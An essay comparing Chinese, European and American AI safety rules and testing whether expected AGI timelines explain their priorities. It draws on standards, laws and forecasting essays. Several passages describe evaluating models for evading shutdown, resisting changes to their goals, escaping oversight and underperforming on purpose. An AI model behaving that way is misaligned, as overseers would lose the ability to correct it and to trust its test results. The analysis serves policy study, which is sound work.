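# How expected AI timelines shape the safety rules that research communities build

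## AI timelines, safety rules and the question that links them

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) guard against different risks. Some require checking a chatbot's answers for banned content, while others require developers to test whether a model evades shutdown. Governments and companies use both kinds in very different proportions, and one suggested reason is that their experts expect very capable AI at different dates. Researchers use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

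*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation in effect since November 2025, sets out detailed tests of a chatbot's answers. A company that offers a chatbot to the public builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. The 17 risks about politics, public morals and discrimination get at least 50 questions each, and the others, such as leaks of trade secrets, get at least 20 each. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. Another set contains questions it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs and health, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of these.

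The Chinese test, which a model can fail by talking freely about politics, does not show whether the model would resist shutdown. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter for companies whose models rank among the most capable. One risk they must assess is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Before release, the company works out how this could happen, evaluates the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and assesses again. Evaluators look at abilities and tendencies, such as whether the model can escape oversight or resists changes to its goals. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must allow for a model that underperforms on purpose.

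### Three kinds of rule

A content rule governs what an AI system may output or how its output must be labelled. A deployment-harm rule covers injury, discrimination, fraud or other damage from AI products in use. A loss-of-control rule requires testing for, reporting or preventing loss of control, including before release. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

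One document can contain all three. The European code includes discrimination, hateful or false content, and loss of control among the risks companies should consider for a model, but it does not give them equal weight. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and false content are only examples of other risks a company might identify. The Chinese standard is also mixed. It covers users' health, privacy and limits on minors' time online alongside banned political content, but its list of 31 risks does not include loss of control.

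Rules are harder to sort when two countries treat the same danger differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese state-linked safety test that placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. That test checks a model's answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, instead framed chemical and biological risk in terms of ability, as how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. Neither is a loss-of-control rule, because the danger in both is a person who controls the model and uses it to do harm.

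### Why a timeline is a spread of dates

The milestone in most timelines is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of researchers often use a more demanding definition, such as machines that outperform people at every task, and changing the definition can move the median answer by decades. Two communities that seem to disagree about timelines may therefore only be using different definitions.

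Even with a fixed definition, "a two-year timeline" is ambiguous. It most naturally means an average, but *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the average is undefined for anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving. The speaker may mean the average over only the futures in which AGI arrives, or the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Some people quote the mode, the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports the mode and the median separately.

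An AI forecast can have a most likely year that is close and still span decades. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implies a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. On these figures, a legislator who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

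For the same reason, two people with the same median can differ widely on the next five years. Write F(t) for the probability that AGI arrives within t years. The median m is the point at which F(m) = 1/2. If m is more than five years away, the median fixes F(5) only to somewhere between zero and one half. Suppose that two forecasters both give 2040, fourteen years off, and that both use a lognormal curve, which has one peak and a long tail of late dates. Then

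F(5) = Φ((ln 5 − ln 14) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the width of the curve. A confident forecaster with σ = 0.4 has an 80 percent range of roughly 8 to 23 years and a five-year probability of about 0.5 percent. An unsure one with σ = 1.2 has a range of roughly 3 to 65 years and a five-year probability of about 20 percent. They agree on the median and differ fortyfold on the near term.

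Real forecasts can be very uncertain. The Forethought essay gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Its 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. It also urges governments to hedge against early arrival. A survey that recorded only the median would group the essay's author with people who expect such AI fairly late, and a prediction that those people neglect loss of control would be wrong about him.

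### From forecast to rule: three claims

The hypothesis is that longer expected AI timelines shift governance toward rules on content and deployment harms and away from rules on loss of control. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, states that the basis of policy debates changes if AI transforms national power only in ten years or later. Its example is American export controls on chips. Extending this point to safety rules requires a chain of three claims, any one of which could be false.

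**Research communities differ in their expected AI timelines.** A research community here means the researchers, laboratory staff and expert advisers a government or company relies on for its understanding of AI. Testing the claim requires putting the same question, with the same definition, to several communities in the same period and comparing the whole distributions of their answers. Differences within a country may be as large as those between countries. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes a Shanghai conference in July 2024 at which Wen Gao, who directs a major laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI, called AGI a distant possibility. At the same event, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Bowen Zhou of Shanghai AI Lab argued for an urgent shift of research toward safety. Gao also complicates the hypothesis because three years earlier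 he had co-written a paper warning that a self-improving AGI would by default end in catastrophe, which shows that someone can expect AGI to be distant and still be gravely concerned about it.

**Their rules differ in the predicted direction.** Where experts expect AGI late, the safety regime, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company commitments that govern AI risk in one place, should contain fewer or weaker loss-of-control rules. Early evidence comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who coded 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line against a fixed list of risks and governance methods. The Chinese texts showed some concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, but the American texts discussed these risks far more widely. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is modest. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, took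 their American company texts from only three leading developers, and left out state laws. They also recorded what the documents discuss rather than what anyone is required to do.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as building expertise and facilities for evaluating models, from policies that make sense only on some timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. This distinction makes the prediction more specific. If they are right, a forecast that advanced AI will arrive late should do little to stop a country from founding a testing institute, but it should affect whether the country imposes strict duties on developers.

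It is much harder to establish that a forecast helped to cause a rule than that the two are correlated. A researcher has to show that the forecast came before the rule and reached the people who drafted it, and that the rule would have been different without it. Forecasts may reach drafters through different people in different countries. In China, according to Sheehan, academics fill the advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, while company executives often dominate the American debate. A researcher who looked for the influence of forecasts among the same group in both countries could easily miss it in one.

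Policy preferences can also influence which forecast people use. Forethought warns that ministers who hear that the dates are uncertain may adopt whichever credible date suits them. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts also attract money and talent, and so affect the progress they predict. They add that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently. Short timelines do not always lead to strict rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how people present AGI as imminent to argue for fast investment and light regulation.

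There are three competing explanations for the safety rules that research communities build. Forecasts may set their priorities, because people guard first against the risks they expect first. Political systems and national resources may set those priorities instead, so a state that already polices online speech or is short of computing power would write much the same rules whatever its experts forecast. Or the rules may depend on whether people believe they can keep advanced AI under control, whenever it arrives.

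### Five questions for reading a document

Laws, standards, company policies and speeches can use the same words with very different force. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Does the document name loss of control?
2. Is that part binding?
3. Does it apply during training, during internal use or at release?
4. Who enforces it, and with what penalty?
5. Does the document state an expected date for advanced AI, or a pace of progress?

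The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) regulates developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its findings mention loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, although each company sets its own thresholds. Their duties cover internal use as well as release, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, by default every three months. The Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm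 Skadden explains in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law gives no date for AGI, but it describes the frontier as "rapidly evolving" and requires a state department to review its main definitions every year from 2027.

Other documents are harder to interpret because their key terms are ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as Sheehan explains, and may refer to anything from rogue AI to politically sensitive posts. When senior Chinese leaders called for AI that is "reliable and controllable", the context for years suggested that they meant national control over the technology, with little thought of systems that escape their operators. A keyword search would count such phrases as concern about loss of control.

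Some rules are more binding than others. Companies can choose whether to sign the European code, but the European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance with the underlying law in another way. The Chinese standard's GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, but the standard supports the filing and registration of chatbot services, so a provider takes some risk by ignoring it. Its English translators say that officials may struggle to enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

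The stage at which a rule applies matters because a model can evade its developer before any customer has used it. The Chinese standard applies only to public services, so it does not cover that case. The European code also covers development and has companies run lighter evaluations at set points, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

A statement can warn about AI's risks and pace without binding anyone. In 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for measures to forestall loss of control. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that gathers evidence of Chinese willingness to cooperate and therefore favors statements of this kind. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records a joint statement from 2024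 in which Chinese and Western scientists were a little more specific about timing, warning of catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control "within our lifetimes". That phrase covers both a five-year and a fifty-year forecast, and the statement created no duty for any developer.

Few rules contain a forecast, but the European code requires one. For each risk that a signatory divides into tiers of severity, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It may give a range of years or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. Companies make these estimates about their own models after the rule is in place, so the estimates are useful evidence of what developers expect, but not evidence that an expected date led anyone to write the rule.

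## The case that forecasts set safety priorities

Some policy arguments depend explicitly on when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is expected to arrive. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced AI chips, which infuriated former officials who favor a hard line on China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen…* gave the decision conditional support, arguing that the critics' concerns depend on superintelligence being close. Without a clear path to it, strict controls may not work and may needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article cited a plateau in AI progress as evidence, which the advances of 2026 have made outdated. Export controls are not safety rules for developers, but this is the kind of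 reasoning that supporters of the forecast explanation have in mind, since a different expected date would lead to a different policy.

Forecasts could affect safety rules in four ways. Officials may discount distant harms, or regulate only what they can already test. They may avoid treaties and institutions they don't expect to have time to build. Forecasts may also influence who becomes an expert on loss of control, and so whose advice officials hear.

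### Distant harms count for less

Governments have limited staff and money, and they tend to deal first with harm that is already happening. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese policymakers until recently took AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway systems less seriously than political and social risks, and concentrated on issues like deepfakes and labelling AI content. He attributes this partly to their not expecting superintelligence soon.

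Other observers describe the same outlook. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming. According to an account cited in *China's AI Strategy* (2025), by the American think tank AEI, some delegates to China's legislature called for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023. At the 2024 session, most saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, and proposals for basic AGI research lost support to industrial uses. Expected dates and research priorities changed together here, although the delegates were discussing industrial policy, not safety.

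American skeptics reason similarly. In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that, if they are possible at all, they are many technical innovations away. He questions whether superintelligence is possible as well as when it might arrive, so his timeline alone cannot explain why he dismisses the warning.

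Ordinary discounting of future harms is too weak to explain why officials would neglect a catastrophe. At 3 percent a year, a harm twenty years away counts about 55 percent as much as the same harm today (1/1.03²⁰ ≈ 0.55). Losing control of AI would still rank above deepfakes if its weight were halved. Supporters of the forecast explanation need a stronger reason for delay, such as ministers' failure to look past the next election, or a belief that later officials will know more and still have time to act.

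Chan cites China's climate policy as a case where beliefs changed before policy did. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding commitments for years. It was short of electricity, and its leaders held that industrialized countries had caused most of the problem. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western plot to slow the country's development. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change affected China, and their 2006 report found that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food security. By 2011, clean technology was a core part of the national five-year plan. Chan argues that Chinese leaders came to believe in the danger and were not only seeking energy security, because a country worried about energy alone would not work so hard to give up coal, which China has in abundance.

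The parallel supports the idea that beliefs can change policy, but the 2006 report changed two beliefs at once. It made the harm seem current instead of future, and the problem seem domestic instead of foreign. Chan draws his lesson mainly from the second change. He wants AI safety to become a Chinese priority instead of a foreign demand, and says China can take large-scale AI risks more seriously without expecting AGI soon. Policy also changed slowly. In 2007, President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that growth was the foremost priority for developing ones.

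### Regulators write rules for what they can test

A regulator can count how many of a chatbot's answers contain banned content, as China's chatbot standard requires. It is much harder to measure how a system that does not yet exist would respond to an attempt to shut it down. Harms that people can observe and trace to a product also attract rules more easily. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. People can usually tell when a faulty vehicle has caused an accident, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act on them.

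Narayanan and Kapoor also defend this preference for demonstrated harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity because of harms that are anticipated but not yet seen. Burdening companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypassing normal lawmaking, also makes it more extraordinary. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it. A licence for releasing powerful models would need far more justification than a rule on a product that has already injured people.

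A forecast affects how risky it is to wait for better tests, though it does not by itself change how hard testing is. An official who expects AGI in 2045 can wait for better tests, while one who expects it in 2028 must either write rules around poor tests or accept that no rule will be ready. Forecasts should matter less as tests improve, because even an official who expects AGI late can then require them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that checking for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluations for powerful models.

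### From slow diffusion to resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* contains the most developed argument from a slow timeline to a set of rules. It separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and their adoption, and argues that each has its own speed limits. Factories took about forty years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. AI use has grown considerably since then. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing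 were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

From this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform society over decades and that institutions will have time to regulate how people use it. They think most risks come from deployment, so regulators are right to focus more on use than on development. They expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it more power.

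"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. The term means that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. The paper compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way. The paper argues that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

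"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. Resilience policies include stronger cyberdefenses, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper rejects "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on models that anyone can download. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that concentrating AI in a few companies means one flaw or leak could affect everyone who relies on them.

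This is close to the shift that the hypothesis predicts, but an expected date for AGI plays only a small part in it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They mention a forecast that gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They do not dispute the number, but they object that the forecast defined parity by exam questions, which reveal little about AI's effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that readers who moved toward their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them may have misunderstood that view. The forecast that matters to them is about how fast society changes and whether people stay in charge during that change.

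Slow adoption does not support all of their policies either. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labor market but called for strong government action on cyber and biological risks. In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that attackers need not wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their position on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They think limits on access would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, so they would rather spend on defenses for hospitals, schools and power grids.

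People with opposite views of AI can support similar policies. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, yet grants that the policy conclusions may be correct because the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their means of attack. A government that rejects limits on models may therefore hold either view, so a researcher could be wrong to infer its forecast from its rules.

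### Slow instruments need time

Forecasts affect what people who already worry about loss of control choose to work on. Delaney (2026), in *What timelines to act on*, matches kinds of safety work to timelines. Work on policy inside AI companies can matter even if AGI is very close, and work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline. Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on medium and longer timelines. Some treaties require many steps in sequence, so a late rush cannot produce them.

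Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons for treating Chinese policy as a long project. Building a strong community of AI safety researchers in China would probably take many years, and China's attitude would matter more if AGI came later. According to the note, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely build the first transformative AI. If that happens by 2035, the United States is still the favorite but China has a substantial chance, and if it happens by 2045, the two are about equally likely to lead.

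Delaney leans toward planning for the date by which a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI, which is fairly early. He argues that few people are preparing for an early arrival, so each person who does has more impact, and that switching to slower plans later is easier than speeding up at the last moment. He also gives reasons to plan for later dates. People early in their careers will have more influence by then, and those who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may have better chances under another government.

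If strategists follow this advice, those who expect AGI soon will work more on company policies, such as promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated ability. Those who expect it late will have more reason to work on treaties and public institutions. This fits poorly with the main hypothesis, because a late forecast would then lead to more public rules on loss of control. The mechanism predicts where such rules appear better than it predicts how many there are.

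A broad forecast also weakens the claim that treaties are worthwhile only if AGI is far off. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate, is worthless if AGI comes first, and keeps its full value otherwise. If there is a one in five chance of AGI within five years, the effort still has four fifths of the expected value it would have if AGI were certain to come later. Only someone nearly certain that AGI will come very soon would abandon the treaty for lack of time.

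MIRI expects powerful AI soon and still wants governments to act. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They call for an aggressive policy response because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. On this view, faster work inside companies cannot replace government action.

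The philosopher Toby Ord expects transformative AI in about a decade, later than many advocates of short timelines do. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he says that a ban on superintelligence and a US-China treaty on it are possible. His forecast leaves time for negotiation, as it should if forecasts shape safety priorities. But he also wants an immediate ban on AI reasoning that people cannot monitor, which would be surprising if late forecasts simply led to weak rules on loss of control.

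### Experts sort themselves by forecast

Someone who expects AGI in fifty years has little reason to spend a career trying to keep it under human control. People who choose that work are therefore likely to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do. A survey of AI safety leaders can help check this. If they do, a ministry that consults specialists in loss of control will hear mostly early dates, while one that consults specialists in discrimination or online content may hear no dates at all. Officials could adopt either group's priorities without discussing a forecast.

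Narayanan and Kapoor describe two entrenched camps in the United States. The AI safety camp has older intellectual roots and an established coalition. The other camp, which is more skeptical of catastrophic risk, came together in 2024, especially during the debate over California's AI safety bill. They criticize safety research for concentrating on the harmful abilities of models and neglecting questions such as how attackers actually use AI. Forethought adds that many members of the AI safety community work at or with leading AI companies, which lets them influence company policy directly.

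If people sort themselves into camps, their forecasts and priorities would correlate, but the forecasts need not come first. Someone may join the field because losing control of AI seems frightening or technically interesting, and later adopt their colleagues' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that each camp's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another, which makes it hard to say that any one belief produced the rest. The sorting is also incomplete, since Wen Gao has both called AGI distant and warned that it could be catastrophic.

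### AGI without superintelligence

Forecasts can also differ about what happens after AGI. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He suspects that this affects how they think about risk, and adds that accepted opinion can change quickly. His suspicion is plausible, because a company that expects AI to stay near human ability may plan to supervise it like staff and worry more about misuse, jobs and ownership. If the company instead expected AI to far surpass its makers, it would have to ask whether they could supervise AI at all.

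The evidence so far is mixed. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), an opinion column in Yicai Global, treats AGI and superintelligence as separate goals with many obstacles between them, which fits Thibodeau's impression. But he also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, "a very plain idea". People who believe in this process have less reason to expect AI to level off near human ability. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Thibodeau cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the article does not call for slower development.

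*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within six months to a year, but he fears that a few companies, Anthropic above all, will control the most advanced AI while everyone else makes do with weaker systems. His remedy is cheap, open access to frontier models. If DeepSeek followed his view, it would release its models widely, and his forecast would not have contributed to any rule on loss of control.

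### How dates and priorities come apart

Forethought's 2026 note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, answers people who say that safety work matters most if AGI comes soon. They set aside how likely each date is and ask how much good a given effort would do if that date turned out to be right. Let p be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and V the value of the future if people avoid one. Then

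value of reducing takeover risk = Δp × V,

value of improving the future without a takeover = p × ΔV,

where Δp and ΔV are the changes that the effort brings about. A date affects all four quantities, and not always in the same direction. With more time, safety researchers can gather more money, knowledge and colleagues, but governments may also take up the problem and leave them less to add.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the probability of a near-best future. Taylor's figures are 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario. Power is more likely to end up in very few hands if AGI comes early, and authoritarian governments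 are likely to have more influence if it comes late. Taylor and MacAskill describe many of the inputs as guesses and say that the same exercise on another day could easily have favored 2027.

They conclude that work against takeover probably does the most good if AGI is two to ten years away. They advise researchers and policymakers who can start at once to concentrate on the early part of that range, and funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore have different priorities. They think work on improving a future without a takeover probably does the most good if AGI is more than ten years away, partly because they expect slower progress and better preparation to make a takeover less likely. This gives the hypothesis little support, because they do not rank the two kinds of work against each other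 for any one date, and improving the future, for example by preventing coups that use AI, has little to do with checking a chatbot's answers.

MacAskill, Taylor and Delaney advise people on what to do under each timeline, while Chan and Thibodeau explain what Chinese officials and companies already do. Either kind of claim could be true without the other. A ministry might ignore loss of control because its advisers expect AGI late, even though a wide range of possible dates is a reason to prepare now, as Forethought's essay on broad timelines argues. The strategists' advice might also be sound but never reach anyone who drafts laws.

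## The case that political systems and national resources set them

A country's existing powers, laws and industries may shape its safety rules more than its experts' forecasts do. A government with long experience of product safety may treat AI as another product, and one that listens closely to its technology companies may write rules they can accept. Expecting AGI ten years sooner would barely change either set of rules.

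### Control and speed in China

American arguments about AI are mostly about safety versus speed, or how fast the most capable models should advance given people's ability to test and secure them. Lee (2026), of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese officials mainly weigh control against speed. "Control" means the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order, which the spread of AI could weaken. "Speed" includes both how quickly models improve and how quickly the economy adopts AI. Lee links these concerns to parts of the Chinese state and also identifies a smaller group that works on frontier risks.

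| Body | Role | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage abroad, political security at home | Control |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments, labels on synthetic media | Control |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including the "AI+" adoption plan | Speed |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, including "AI+" | Speed |
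| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy, including trial rules on ethics review | Frontier risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research on AI safety, including "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous models | Frontier risk |

The "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centers and show that people use them. Lee calls the map imperfect, since MIIT helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework. Every agency also answers to the same Party leadership. But the people who work on frontier risk appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

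In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing development, and Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the government as a whole took the same position.

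Chen took advanced AI seriously, warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). As the minister responsible for countering foreign spies and domestic unrest, he saw the most capable models as a foreign threat and a source of unrest. His job explains that emphasis at least as well as any forecast does.

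### Why developers worry about content first

A company must file its chatbot with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before launching it in China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions co-written by a body that helped draft the chatbot standard. Some test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or a public artwork as a possible form of extremism. The researchers also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some programs but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

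Lee writes that developers usually worry more about breaking such rules than about what a future model might be able to do, because a political violation can jeopardize their business. A company that fails the content test for filing may lose its product at once, while the damage from a runaway model, which the test does not assess, would fall on everyone. A founder who expects AGI in 2028 therefore has the same reason to pass the test as one who expects it in 2048.

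Developers may be more concerned than the rules suggest. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Seventeen Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them also contributed to the chatbot standard. China Media Project infers from this overlap that the pledge probably reflects the Party's idea of safety, which puts political security first. That is possible, but companies also have a commercial reason to help draft a standard they will have to meet, whatever they think about catastrophe.

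### One word for safety and security

Chinese agencies use *anquan*, which means both safety and security, to describe very different risks. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive posts and content that infringed people's economic or social rights.

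In July 2024 the Party's leaders used the word differently when they called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared in the part of their policy plan on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological threats, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that they meant large-scale threats to the public, although which ones remained unclear.

People who want faster growth can also appeal to *anquan*. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Lee also asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for AI to stay under human control.

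### Inherited law in Europe, elections and companies in America

Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that many observers describe Chinese AI regulation as "vertical" and the European Union's as "horizontal". Vertical rules each deal with one technology, such as deepfakes, while a horizontal law covers many uses. The EU had a model for such a law in its product-safety rules, which require makers of toys and medical devices to show that their products meet set requirements before selling them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it applied the same method to AI systems with high-risk uses.

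The method suits software that screens job applicants, because regulators know what the software is for and whom it might harm. It suits general-purpose models less well, and lawmakers added separate duties for them during the negotiations. The inheritance explains why the law starts from a product's intended use, without any assumption about when AGI will arrive, but not why the later code of practice includes loss of control among the risks for companies to assess, since that danger does not arise with products such as toys.

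In the United States, a federal law normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, so a party that controls only one of these can usually block it. Presidents often use executive orders instead, which their successors can cancel. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration also renamed the country's AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note its emphasis on AI's opportunities over safety in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. An election had changed the government, but experts had not suddenly pushed back their AGI estimates that winter, so this is one of the clearest cases of a rule changing without a matching change in forecasts.

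Companies influence the rules too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law he signed a year later lets developers set their own risk thresholds. Forecasts may still play a role, since a company that expects to build AGI soon has more to lose from delay and may fight strict rules harder.

### Resources may shape the forecasts

A country's resources may influence its forecasts as well as its rules. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that American and Chinese researchers each imagine AGI in terms of what their country already has. The United States has plenty of advanced chips, and its leading AI companies expect software to automate coding and then AI research, with each model helping to build the next. Many executives talk of dramatic progress within months.

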